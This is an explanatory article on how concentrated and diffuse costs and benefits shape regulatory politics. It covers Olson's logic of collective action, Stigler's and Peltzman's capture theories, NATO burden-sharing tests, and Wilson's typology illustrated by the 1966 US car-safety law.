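# Concentrated and Diffuse Costs and Benefits in Theories of Regulatory Politics

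## What concentrated and diffuse costs and benefits are

A cost or benefit is concentrated when it falls on few actors, each with a large stake, and diffuse when it spreads over many actors, each with a small one. Economists and political scientists use these terms to explain why governments adopt some rules and drop others, often with little regard to the total good or harm a rule would do. A tariff on imported sugar, for example, brings a small number of growers a good deal of money apiece and costs every household a few dollars a year. A limit on smoke from power stations has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, because a handful of electricity companies pay for it and everyone downwind breathes slightly cleaner air.

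The economists Mancur Olson and George Stigler and the political scientist James Q. Wilson developed the modern form of the idea between 1965 and 1980. They disagreed about how often small groups get the policies they want.

"Concentrated" and "diffuse" describe the size of each actor's stake, not the total. A benefit worth billions is diffuse if nobody's share is large enough to be worth fighting for. The shares of a diffuse benefit can also be unequal. Protecting the ozone layer helps everyone exposed to sunlight, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that fair-skinned people gain far more from it than dark-skinned people do.

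### Collective goods and free riding

Diffuse interests are hard to defend because defending them produces a collective good. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) defined a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group if any member consumes it. An army that protects one resident of a town also protects the neighbour who paid nothing towards it. Whether a good is collective depends on the group. In Olson's example, a parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private good for people who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands.

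Economists often add another property, jointness of supply, meaning that a good costs no more to provide when more people enjoy it. Olson did not require this property. He called the higher price that firms in an industry get by holding back output a collective good because every firm receives it, including those that held nothing back, even though each extra sale by one firm comes at the expense of the others.

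By this definition, laws are collective goods too. A tariff raises the price producers receive, whether or not they lobbied for it. Repealing the tariff would likewise be a collective good for consumers.

Free riding is enjoying a collective good while leaving others to contribute to it. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions under which the temptation arises. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member's own contribution probably costs that member more than it returns to them; and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. A few members may then contribute while the rest free ride, or nobody may contribute and the good is never provided. In the second case there is a free rider problem but no free riders, because there is no good to enjoy. A consumer lobby that never forms is an example of this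 second case, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

In 1739–40, David Hume described how group size affects cooperation. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

People can contribute by giving up resources to produce something, as they do when they pay dues to a campaign, or by restraining themselves, as a factory does when it limits its own smoke. Contests over pollution involve both kinds of contribution. Free riding is not always the best choice. Someone content to let millions of other taxpayers fund the police might well join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police, because the patrol would noticeably improve their own safety.

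### Regulation as a transfer

Regulations move money, safety or opportunity from some people to others. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) discusses the quotas that then limited oil imports into the United States. The quotas raised the cost of petroleum products to Americans by $5 billion or more a year, which was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people. Stigler estimated that the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

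Many rules create more value than they destroy. A ban on dumping poison in a river, for example, may be worth far more to the people downstream than it costs the factory. But such a rule is still a transfer, because its costs and benefits fall on different people, and those who bear the costs have a reason to resist it however large the net gain.

A regulation can also benefit some firms in an industry while hurting others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post on the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler, gives two American examples. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their high administrative costs led many smaller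 banks to exit. A large firm can therefore benefit overall from a safety rule that raises its own costs, if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more.

### Five firms and 100 million people

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would cost five firms $20 million each and give each of 100 million people a benefit worth $5. The firms would lose $100 million, the public would gain $500 million, and the country would be $400 million better off.

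Suppose one of the 100 million is deciding whether to write to her representative, and the letter would cost her $3 in postage and time. She will get her $5 if the rule passes, whether or not she writes, so the letter benefits her only by improving the rule's chances. It would have to raise them by 60 percentage points to be worth $3. A generous guess is that a single letter raises them by one in a million, which is worth five ten-thousandths of a cent to her.

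The same letter is an excellent investment for the public as a whole. It costs $3 and raises the chance of a $500 million gain by one in a million, which is worth $500. But the writer pays the whole $3 and receives almost none of the $500, so neither she nor anyone else has a financial reason to write.

For each firm, by contrast, a $1 million campaign against the rule breaks even on average if it lowers the chance of passage by five percentage points, and gains the firm $1 million on average if it lowers the chance by ten. Defeating the rule is a collective good for the five firms, so each would prefer that another paid. Still, any of them has enough at stake to pay alone if necessary, and a group of five can easily arrange to share the cost.

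To match that campaign, the public would need to raise $1 million, or a dollar each from a million people, one in every hundred beneficiaries. Finding and persuading them could easily cost more than a dollar a head. Olson listed what a serious lobbying effort has to pay for: public relations experts, advertising, and organisers who arrange "spontaneous grass roots" meetings and get members to write to Congress. Even the letters are therefore often paid for by an organisation. In 1947 the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, spent over $4.6 million.

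Political effort depends only loosely on the total benefit. If the gain rises to $50 a person, the public stands to gain $5 billion, fifty times what the firms would lose, but a letter is still worth writing only if it shifts the odds by at least six percentage points. If the total stays at $500 million but goes to fifty hospitals at $10 million each, the hospitals will hire lobbyists. If the rule instead gives the five firms $20 million each and costs 100 million people $5 each, the country is $400 million worse off, yet nearly all the organised effort goes into passing the rule.

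The example is deliberately simple. People do write to politicians out of anger, conviction or duty, whether or not the expected benefit justifies the postage. Olson answered this sort of objection by pointing out that no major modern state has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes, even though patriotism is about as strong as a shared feeling gets. His argument is good for large, continuing expenses but weaker for a letter, which costs little and which some people enjoy writing. The firms might also pass the cost on. If they could recover the whole $100 million from the same 100 million people through higher prices, each person would pay $1 for a $5 benefit, and the firms would have little reason to fight.

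### Who organises, who wins, and who shapes enforcement

The arithmetic above bears on who organises, but it does not settle who gets the law they want. People who never write a letter can still vote, and a politician looking for a cause can take up theirs even if they have not organised. Stigler thought that a direct and informed vote would have rejected the oil import quotas, but that voting on every such issue would be prohibitively expensive, so voters leave these decisions to representatives with wide discretion. Organised groups also lose. Olson observed that individual American industries were good at winning tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws.

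Enforcement is a separate contest, usually out of public view. A statute may leave officials to decide the exact limits, deadlines, exemptions and number of inspections. Suppose the five-firm rule passes and the regulator then grants an exemption that halves both its cost and its benefit. Each firm saves $10 million, while each member of the public loses $2.50 and will probably never find out. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a set of notes that applies Wilson's ideas to health policy, describes a similar sequence in which public enthusiasm carries a measure through, interest wanes, and special interests recapture the agencies. The notes do not measure how often this happens, and they mix Wilson's views with their author's personal experience, so the sequence is something to look for in a particular case, not a law of politics.

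Confusing these questions leads to bad inferences. If an agency favours the industry it regulates twenty years after its founding, that does not show that the industry asked for the agency. A public victory in the legislature is poor evidence that regulated firms now pay the costs the law was meant to impose.

### Contests inside a country and between countries

Within a country, firms, voters and officials compete over regulation, and the result can be a law that binds those who opposed it. When states compete over international regulation, any treaty they reach generally binds only the states that join. A state that stays outside an environmental treaty still benefits from its members' restraint, and no world government can tax it for free riding.

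The same five firms and 100 million people can produce quite different politics at the two levels. If they are all in one country, that country gains $400 million by adopting the rule and has nothing to negotiate with other countries, so any conflict over the rule is domestic.

Suppose the people are spread over ten countries of 10 million each, and five of those countries have one firm each. If each firm's compliance yields a fifth of the total benefit, it is worth $1 to every person, so the firm's own country gains $10 million and bears a cost of $20 million. No government gains by regulating its firm alone. If all five regulate, each receives $50 million at a cost of $20 million, a net gain of $30 million. But each would gain $40 million at no cost if it stayed out while the other four regulated. This is a free rider problem among states, and it would exist even if no firm lobbied.

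If all five firms were in one of the ten countries, that country would pay $100 million and receive $50 million, so its government would have reason to refuse even if it cared only about its citizens' total welfare. The other nine countries would gain $450 million between them and could afford to compensate it if they could agree on who pays.

The levels also affect each other. A government may oppose a treaty that would benefit its country, because the firms that would lose are organised at home and the citizens who would gain are not. An observer who looked only at the negotiations would mistake this opposition for a defence of the national interest.

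Whether climate change is a free rider problem depends on whether the parties are nations or individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a free rider problem among nations, on the assumption that nations persist through time, because all of them will end up worse off than if all had restricted their emissions. It seems not to be one among living individuals. Older and richer people today pass most of the cost of their emissions to younger people and to the future poor, so they would not have been better off if everyone had restricted emissions. Negotiators could reach an agreement that solves the problem between nations and still have to ask present voters for a sacrifice that mostly benefits other people.

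### The puzzle of ozone, climate and frontier AI

Three cases look, at first sight, like the five-firm rule. A few chemical companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that damage the ozone layer, while almost everyone stood to gain from a ban. Fossil-fuel producers and heavy industry stand to lose from limits on greenhouse gases, while the benefits spread across the whole world and over generations. Since 2023 legislators have been arguing about rules for frontier AI firms, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those firms would bear much of the cost, and the public would benefit if the rules worked. The AI contest is still open, but the other two have gone very differently from each other. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to end it. They have been negotiating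 over climate since the early 1990s, but the world emits more carbon dioxide now than it did then. Concentrated costs therefore don't always defeat diffuse benefits, and a large total benefit isn't enough to make a policy succeed.

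## Small groups and captured regulators, 1965 to 1976

Before 1965 most social scientists took it for granted that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. American political scientists had built a "group theory" of politics on this assumption. Some writers thought people had an instinct for joining groups. Others thought that large associations had grown up to do the work that families and clans did in simpler societies. Olson rejected both explanations. He wrote that calling something an instinct merely adds a word without explaining the behaviour. He also argued that an association may be useful to a million people without giving any one of them a reason to pay its dues, and he cited surveys which found that the average American did not belong to large voluntary associations.

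Olson's main objection was that groups do not necessarily pursue their common interests just because their members pursue their own. Group theorists had reasoned that they do, but Olson pointed out that economists already knew this to be false of competitive markets. Every firm in an industry gains from a high price, but each also gains by selling more, and their combined output drives the price down. A firm that holds back loses sales and still gets the low price, because it is too small to move the market. Olson argued that a producer deciding whether to pay dues to a lobby for price supports faces the same choice and will likewise act in its own interest by not paying.

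### Olson's condition

Suppose a collective good costs C and is worth V to a group as a whole, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member gains by paying the entire cost alone if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. Olson wrote that when some member meets this condition, there is a "presumption" that the group will get the good.

If a good is worth 100 to a group and costs 20, the ratio of cost to value (C/V) is 0.2, so any member who receives more than a fifth of the benefit would gain by paying for all of it.

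If the group has four equal members, each receives 25, and one who pays the whole cost of 20 still gains 5. Each would rather have the full 25 while someone else pays, so they may all wait for one another. Olson admitted this could happen but doubted that all of them would keep making that mistake forever.

If a group of ten equal members can obtain a benefit worth 100 at a cost of 20, each member receives 10, and anyone who paid the whole cost alone would lose 10. Nobody will pay alone, although the group as a whole would gain 80.

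If one of the ten members instead receives 25 percent of the benefit, that member gains 5 by paying the whole cost. The other nine share the remaining 75, about 8.3 each, and pay nothing. Both groups have ten members and want the same good at the same price, but only the unequal group is likely to get it.

The condition determines whether any member will pay for the good, but not how much of it they will buy. A member who receives a quarter of the benefit will stop spending when another dollar would bring the group less than $4, because the member's own share would then be less than $1. The group as a whole would gain from every dollar that returned more than $1, so even a group that provides itself with a collective good usually gets too little of it.

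The same reasoning explains what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small, a term he said carried no moral judgment. In the unequal group of ten, each small member receives a twelfth of the benefit and would spend a dollar only if it brought the group at least $12. The large member has already spent past that point, so the small members have no reason to add anything. Olson conceded that the real outcome is usually less lopsided, because a member who has spent heavily starts to value the remaining money more, while members who have received the benefit for free feel richer and may want to buy a little more of it.

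### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson used this reasoning to classify groups. In a privileged group, at least one member meets the condition, so the group can get its collective good without organisation. The group of four equal members and the group of ten unequal members are both privileged.

An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough that members notice whether any one of them is paying. The ten equal members could be an intermediate group. Two of them splitting the cost would only break even, but three would each pay about 6.7 for a benefit of 10. They would need at least a tacit agreement, and Olson thought theory could not predict whether they would reach one. Each might pay for fear that the others would stop if he stopped, or refuse to pay in the hope that they would carry on without him.

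A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. If a thousand people equally share a benefit of 100, each gets 0.1, while the good still costs 20. Olson expected some critics to object that a sensible member would pay anyway, knowing that if he refused, others would too and the organisation would fail. He answered that losing one subscriber does not noticeably raise the burden on any other, so one person's refusal will not make others refuse.

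A larger group must also spend more on finding, persuading and bargaining with its members before it gets any of the good. Olson concluded that the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests. Later theorists corrected that claim, and the example of the ten unequal members already shows that size is not the only factor. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture also affect how many privileged and latent groups a society contains.

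Olson had little direct evidence about small groups. He cited the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4. These figures fit the theory, but larger bodies had set up these groups and chosen their size, so the data don't show that small groups form more readily on their own.

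His distinction between markets and politics is more useful for the study of regulation. Firms that restrict output to raise prices want as few rivals as possible, and one firm that refuses to join can ruin the scheme by expanding its sales. Firms that lobby for a tariff welcome every recruit, because a newcomer shares the cost without using up the benefit. They can usually succeed even if a few firms refuse to join. An industry whose members cannot trust each other to fix prices may therefore cooperate well in politics.

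### Selective incentives

Olson explained the large organisations that do exist by selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that apply only to individuals and depend on whether they contribute. For example, the state fines or jails people who don't pay the taxes that fund the army. Olson (2008) gives other examples in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates his theory. Labour unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in several countries deduct dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives and insurance companies. Medical and legal associations offer journals, referrals and insurance.

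On this view, a large lobby's political strength is a by-product of the other benefits it offers members. A farmer joins for the insurance rebate, and the organisation spends part of his dues lobbying for a tariff that would benefit him whether or not he joined. The size of its membership is therefore poor evidence of how many people care about the tariff. Groups also differ in whether they have anything to sell or withhold. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and cannot make membership a condition of a job. Olson noted that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers, and he said the same of taxpayers and the poor. He expected collective action overall to favour people who were already well placed.

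### The NATO test

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser tested the "exploitation" argument on military spending. An alliance that deters an enemy protects all its members, so its forces are largely a collective good for the member governments. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income. If Big Atlantis spends exactly twice as much on defence, both countries enjoy the same combined force, but an additional unit of it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. The spending therefore cannot be right for both countries. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, and the larger country ends up carrying more than its proportionate share.

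Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted that the bigger a NATO member's economy, the larger the percentage of its income it would spend on defence. They ranked 14 members by gross national product in 1964 and by defence budget as a percentage of that product. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.490. With 14 countries, that was only just statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A different set of figures, for 1960, gave 0.635. The larger members also tended to be richer per head, but the relationship remained when they held income per head constant.

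The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. By the paper's figures, the United States had about 60 percent of the 14 countries' combined output and paid about 71 percent of their combined defence budgets. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share spent on defence, 7.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser's model allows for this, since a country will spend more when its forces also serve a purpose of its own, such as Portugal's campaign against the independence movement in Angola.

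Olson and Zeckhauser then looked at a part of NATO's budget with different rules. Members paid for shared pipelines and supply depots in percentages they had negotiated beforehand, so a country that wanted one more depot paid only its fixed share of the cost. Here the pattern reversed, and smaller members tended to spend a larger percentage of their income. The correlation between national income and that percentage was −0.538. The theory implies this result when members share the cost of every additional unit, but they acknowledged other possible reasons. The facilities were all in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host countries, most of which were smaller members.

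Their other tests gave mixed results. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies paid more of their assessed contributions (0.404). Among rich countries giving foreign aid, larger ones tended strongly to give a bigger share of their income in one set of data (0.770), but in another, covering 12 donors, the relationship (0.439) was too weak to be significant. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that aid is only partly a collective good, because many governments concentrate it on their own former colonies.

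Later work on NATO kept the basic finding but complicated the explanation. *Testing the Theory of Collective Action* analysed the military spending of 15 members from 1950 to 1984. Besides economic size, it considered the intensity of the Cold War, the private aims of three countries in exceptional circumstances, and growing cooperation among the European allies. It concluded that NATO was still best described as a "uniquely privileged group", with deterrence as a nearly pure collective good. Other economists, among them Todd Sandler, treated a defence budget as buying some things useful to every ally and others useful only to the country that pays. On that view, burden sharing can change whenever strategy, weapons, threats or membership change the mix. These tests all concern governments in an alliance, so they support Olson's reasoning about unequal members but don't show that a few firms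 will defeat a large public in a legislature.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

Stigler applied similar reasoning to what organised groups want from the state, a question he had come to through a study of electricity prices in the early 1960s. He and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulating electric utilities had lowered prices for consumers, according to the University of Chicago publication ProMarket (2022). Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that Stigler at first took this to mean that regulation was mostly ineffective, because customers and investors could go elsewhere. Later studies led him to abandon that view, and by 1971 he was arguing that regulation had large effects, which usually benefited the regulated industry.

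Stigler argued that an industry "as a rule" obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly to its advantage. Economists now call this the capture theory. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, rules that hamper substitutes or promote complementary products, and enforced prices. Butter producers, for instance, want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. A cash subsidy is less attractive because it draws new firms into the industry and must then be divided among more recipients. Control over entry avoids this problem. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had been falling for years, even though the freight they carried had grown immensely and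 more than 5,000 applicants a year sought new licences.

George Stigler explained why politicians grant favours to industries by comparing votes with purchases. A traveller who prefers trains to planes shows this every time he buys a ticket, and someone who never travels has no say. A political decision involves everyone at once, including people who know and care little about it, and it binds them all. Voters leave such decisions to representatives, who need votes and money to stay in office, and an organised industry can supply both. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese connects this to Olson's argument that voters with little incentive to learn about a policy can neither reward the politicians who help them nor punish those who hurt them.

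Stigler did not think industries get everything they ask for. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to win more than their share of the benefits. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily consumption, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. Legal procedure is also slow and expensive, and it gives a say to outsiders, such as small towns that resist the closure of an unprofitable railway line.

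Stigler's main statistical evidence came from limits on the weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. In some places the railroads' influence was obvious. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler expected higher limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where better roads could bear the weight. All three relationships were in the expected direction and statistically significant.

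The result is good evidence that regulation follows organised interests, but it doesn't quite support Stigler's main claim, because the limits regulated trucks and the industry that gained was the railroads. The effect of road quality could also come from legislators who wanted to protect weak roads from heavy trucks, which is the public-interest explanation that Stigler was trying to replace.

Stigler's other case was occupational licensing. States say they license barbers and embalmers to protect customers, but licensing also keeps newcomers out and lets existing practitioners charge more. Stigler expected an occupation to win licensing more easily if it was large, well paid and concentrated in cities, and if no cohesive group opposed it. Businesses that employ members of the occupation are more likely to oppose licensing than customers who need a barber once a month, because the businesses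 would have to pay higher wages.

An essay published by ProMarket calls the two case studies crude. They rest on basic regressions without robustness checks, and Stigler described his analysis as "illustrative". Between 1978 and 1980, Congress removed most federal controls on airline and trucking competition, over the objections of many of the firms that the controls had protected. A theory of capture needs to explain why those firms could not keep the controls if they had been able to obtain them.

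### Peltzman's vote-seeking politician

Peltzman, a colleague and former student of Stigler's, changed the model in *Toward a more general theory of regulation* (1976). He asked what price a politician would set for an industry to win as much support as possible. Producers give more support as their profits rise, and consumers give less as the price rises. The politician raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain from producers.

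A hypothetical example shows why this falls short of what the industry wants. Suppose each unit costs $20 to make, and consumers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. Competition would push the price down to $20, where the firms make no profit. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600.

If a regulator cuts the price from $60 to $59, sales rise to 41 units and profit falls to $1,599. The industry loses $1, while existing buyers save $40 in total. Even a politician who cares far more about producers than about consumers would accept that exchange. At the other end of the price range, raising the price from $20 to $21 earns the industry $79 and costs consumers about the same. Because the producers are few and attentive, the increase probably wins more support from them than it loses among consumers, so the politician will allow it.

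The best price for the politician lies in between. Suppose that a dollar of profit wins three times as much support as a dollar of savings for consumers. The best price is then $52. Raising it by another dollar would give the industry about $15 and cost consumers about $47, so the politician would lose more support than he gained, since three times 15 is less than 47. At $52, the industry earns $1,536, or 96 percent of the monopoly profit, and consumers pay $8 less than a monopolist would charge.

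The result doesn't depend on these numbers. At the monopoly price, a small increase adds nothing to profit, so a politician who allowed one would lose consumers' votes and gain nothing in return. As long as consumers react to price at all, the regulated price must be below the monopoly price. Stigler's theory in its starkest form is the special case in which consumers do not react.

Peltzman also concluded that politicians gain most by regulating industries that would otherwise be close to pure competition or pure monopoly, because prices there are furthest from the price that wins the most support. He expected regulation to lean towards producers in a recession and towards consumers in a boom. Researchers can test these predictions, but the basic model is harder to refute because nobody directly observes how much support a dollar of profit buys. Depending on that amount, any price between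 $20 and $60 in the example could be the politician's best choice.

### Predictions for pollution and safety rules

Olson's and Stigler's arguments imply a forecast for environmental law, though neither made one himself. The people who breathe a factory's smoke are a latent group and will mostly stay unorganised, while the few factory owners will organise. If legislators respond to organised pressure, they will pass few or no limits on pollution.

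Stigler acknowledged that some rules burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but called them exceptional. He would have expected most environmental and safety rules that passed to benefit some group of producers. A pollution standard might be stricter for new factories than for old ones, which would protect established firms from competition. A safety rule might fall mainly on a rival industry, as the truck weight limits did.

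Peltzman's version allows voters who care about smoke to win a limited rule, just as consumers can win a price below the monopoly level, but the politician weighs their votes against the losses of a few attentive firms. This still makes it hard to explain a strict, expensive rule that the regulated firms oppose and nobody in the industry profits from. Congress was already passing such laws on pollution and workplace safety when Stigler's article appeared. Peltzman later conceded, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, that the capture theory fits trucking and licensing but that Stigler's qualifier "as a rule" did not easily cover the problems raised by this "social regulation".

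## Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics, 1973 to 1980

Between 1966 and 1970 the United States Congress passed several laws of a kind that Stigler treated as exceptions. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to regulate car design. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 ordered car makers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 percent within about five years. A few large companies faced the costs, while millions of drivers, passengers and city dwellers stood to gain. Few of these people belonged to any group that lobbied for the laws.

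Theories of small-group power implied that this should not happen, although economists had mostly used them to explain why governments regulate too much, as Kahn (1990) points out in *The Politics of Unregulation*. Industries had also resisted rules, as when textile companies helped to weaken fabric flammability standards. The car industry was far more concentrated than textiles, yet it lost. The political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to explain when concentrated industries lose.

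### The car-safety law of 1966

Road accidents killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965. The federal government set safety rules for railways, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states, more than half of which had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Car makers blamed the deaths on drivers and bad roads, and believed that safety did not sell. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021) recounts that Ford advertised a model with many safety features in 1956, and that the industry dropped the subject when the car sold badly.

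Ralph Nader was a young lawyer who had argued in a 1959 magazine article that Detroit carmakers designed cars for style and not for safety. In 1964 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an official at the Department of Labor, hired him as a part-time consultant at $50 a day. In March 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had campaigned on road safety as governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on the subject and took Nader on as an unpaid adviser. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. In it he attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he said was prone to roll over, but his wider argument was that carmakers share the blame for injuries if they fail to protect people in a crash. After a car hits something, the people inside hit the car, and engineers can soften that second impact whether or not the driver was careless.

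General Motors had a lawyer hire private detectives to look for information that would discredit Nader. They asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether his Lebanese parentage might make him anti-Semitic. The day after he testified in February 1966, a guard in a Senate office building became suspicious of two men who had been asking for him, and the police told them to leave. When Ribicoff's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

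He was nearly right. On 22 March the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a hearing broadcast on national television, and Nader's book, which had been selling steadily, became a bestseller. Earlier that month President Lyndon Johnson had sent Congress a bill that allowed the government to set safety standards but did not require it to. Senators made the standards compulsory despite the industry's opposition, according to a University of Delaware history of the law. The Senate passed its version 76 to 0, and the House approved the final text 365 to 0. The act set a deadline of January 1967 for interim standards, banned the sale of new cars that failed them, let federal inspectors into factories and made manufacturers notify owners of defects. *Automotive News*, a trade paper, called it "much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months ago".

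Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* (2021) calls the image of Nader as a lone author-activist partly mythology. Ribicoff had indeed opened his hearings eight months before the book appeared. Some organised support also came from the American Trial Lawyers Association, whose members had a professional interest in defective cars. It published a report called "Murder by Motor", which the Cato Institute's *Oversteer* mentions. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* counted 133 pending lawsuits over the Corvair in September 1966. Still, neither the senator nor the lawyers had produced a national uproar before General Motors sent out its detectives.

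The size of the law's benefit is harder to determine. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the law with an 80 percent fall in road deaths and more than 3.5 million lives saved by 2014. The 80 percent must refer to deaths per mile driven, because about 33,000 Americans still died on the roads in 2014. Deaths per mile had also been falling for decades before 1966. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, so the standards had not reduced deaths. In 2015, the federal safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

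### Lowi's scheme and Wilson's replacement

The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in 1964, before Wilson, that the content of a policy shapes the politics around it. He classified policies by whether the threat of government coercion was remote or immediate, and whether it bore on each person's own conduct or on the conditions in which people act. Gustavsson (1980) sets out the four resulting types in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*.

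Distributive policies hand out grants, tariffs and subsidies case by case, and each claimant pursues its own interest. Regulatory policies punish particular people for breaking a general rule, such as a ban on fraudulent advertising, and Lowi expected organised groups to bargain over them. Redistributive policies change everyone's circumstances at once, as taxes and interest rates do, and divide society into a few large and stable blocs. Constituent policies reorganise the government and mainly concern parties and senior officials.

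Wilson objected in *Political Organizations* (1973) that many policies fit two or more of Lowi's types. He also thought Lowi's predictions were wrong. Car safety was a regulatory policy in Lowi's sense, but Congress passed the law over the protests of one well-organised side instead of brokering a deal between rival lobbies. Lowi's scheme puts that law in the same category as state licensing of barbers, even though car makers opposed the safety standards and barbers wanted to be licensed.

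Wilson proposed to ask who pays and who gains. The stakes need not be money. He counted a motorway that destroys one neighbourhood as a concentrated cost and rising crime as a diffuse one. Nor does a diffuse benefit have to be a collective good in Olson's sense, since a government can easily withhold a pension from someone who has not qualified for it. With two questions and two answers to each, there are four kinds of politics:

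| | Diffuse costs | Concentrated costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse benefits** | Majoritarian politics (the Social Security Act of 1935) | Entrepreneurial politics (the car-safety act of 1966) |
| **Concentrated benefits** | Client politics (airline regulation from 1938) | Interest-group politics (the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970) |

Wilson distinguished between adopting a new policy and revising an old one. He thought organised groups could rarely put a new subject on the public agenda by themselves. That usually took a dramatic event, an unusual leader, a change of political elite or a slow shift in ideas. Once a policy exists, people soon take it for granted, and later arguments are more likely to be about how to divide its costs and benefits.

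### The contest in each cell and the agency that follows

Wilson accepted that Stigler's capture theory describes client politics fairly well. He added that the industry and its agency prefer to keep their arrangement quiet. If critics notice, the industry defends it as a way to prevent fraud or protect safety.

Interest-group politics sets one organised side against another. Wilson's examples include employers and unions fighting over the definition of an unfair labour practice, and wholesalers and retailers over price rules. The resulting law resembles a treaty between them. Neither side controls the agency for long, because the loser of each round looks for new allies or goes to court. For most of the history of the workplace-safety agency that Congress created in 1970, unions have complained that it is too lenient and employers that it is too strict.

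When both costs and benefits are diffuse, small groups have little reason to get involved, and the outcome depends on whether a majority comes to think the policy is worthwhile and a proper job for government. Wilson put the early antitrust laws and social security in this category. An antitrust office investigates different companies from one year to the next, so no single industry has much reason to spend years winning it over. How vigorously the office enforces the law depends more on its lawyers and on the president who appoints its leaders.

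Wilson drew on fieldwork as well as the table. In the late 1970s he sent some of his students into government agencies to see how officials set goals, settled disputes and enforced rules. He wanted to test capture theory, which he thought misguided, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The students' studies of nine agencies make up most of the 1980 book of that name, and Wilson compares them in the last chapter. Some of the agencies had close relations with the industries they regulated but others did not, and a theory in which capture is the rule doesn't explain the difference.

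### How entrepreneurial politics works

Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest of the four kinds to explain with Olson's and Stigler's arguments. Wilson answered that a policy entrepreneur, such as a senator, writer, official or activist, can act for people who have not organised. The entrepreneur uses a scandal or crisis to turn vague public sympathy into anger, and ties the proposal to values that few people will oppose, such as clean air or children's safety. The companies then have to defend themselves in public, where their lobbyists are less useful than in a committee room.

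The entrepreneur also has a private motive. A safer car is a collective good for motorists, but particular people get the credit for it. In the five-firm example, no member of the public had a financial reason to write a letter. A senator who makes himself known as the rule's author can benefit without their letters if some of them remember his name, and television will publicize it at its own expense. Nader wanted a sense of purpose and let politicians have the credit, the reward they value most. Time's *The U.S.'s Toughest Customer* reported that he offered members of Congress the credit for his research and even drafted bills for them.

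This may also explain why such laws are often strict. An entrepreneur does best by campaigning against a simple evil, preferably one he can blame on a particular company, and he loses support if he bargains with those he blames. Gustavsson, summarising a 1974 essay by Wilson, notes that the remedy therefore depends as much on the campaign as on analysis of the problem.

Public attention rarely lasts long. In 1966 W. R. Murphy, the president of Campbell Soup, dismissed Nader's campaign as a fad like the hula hoop and predicted that people would be "on another kick" in six months (quoted in Bollier 2004, *Citizen Action and Other Big Ideas*). Supporters of the bill also worried that attention would fade. *Hell on Wheels*, an article published while the bill was before Congress, warned that "uproars" do not last forever and argued that the country therefore needed a law instead of voluntary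 promises.

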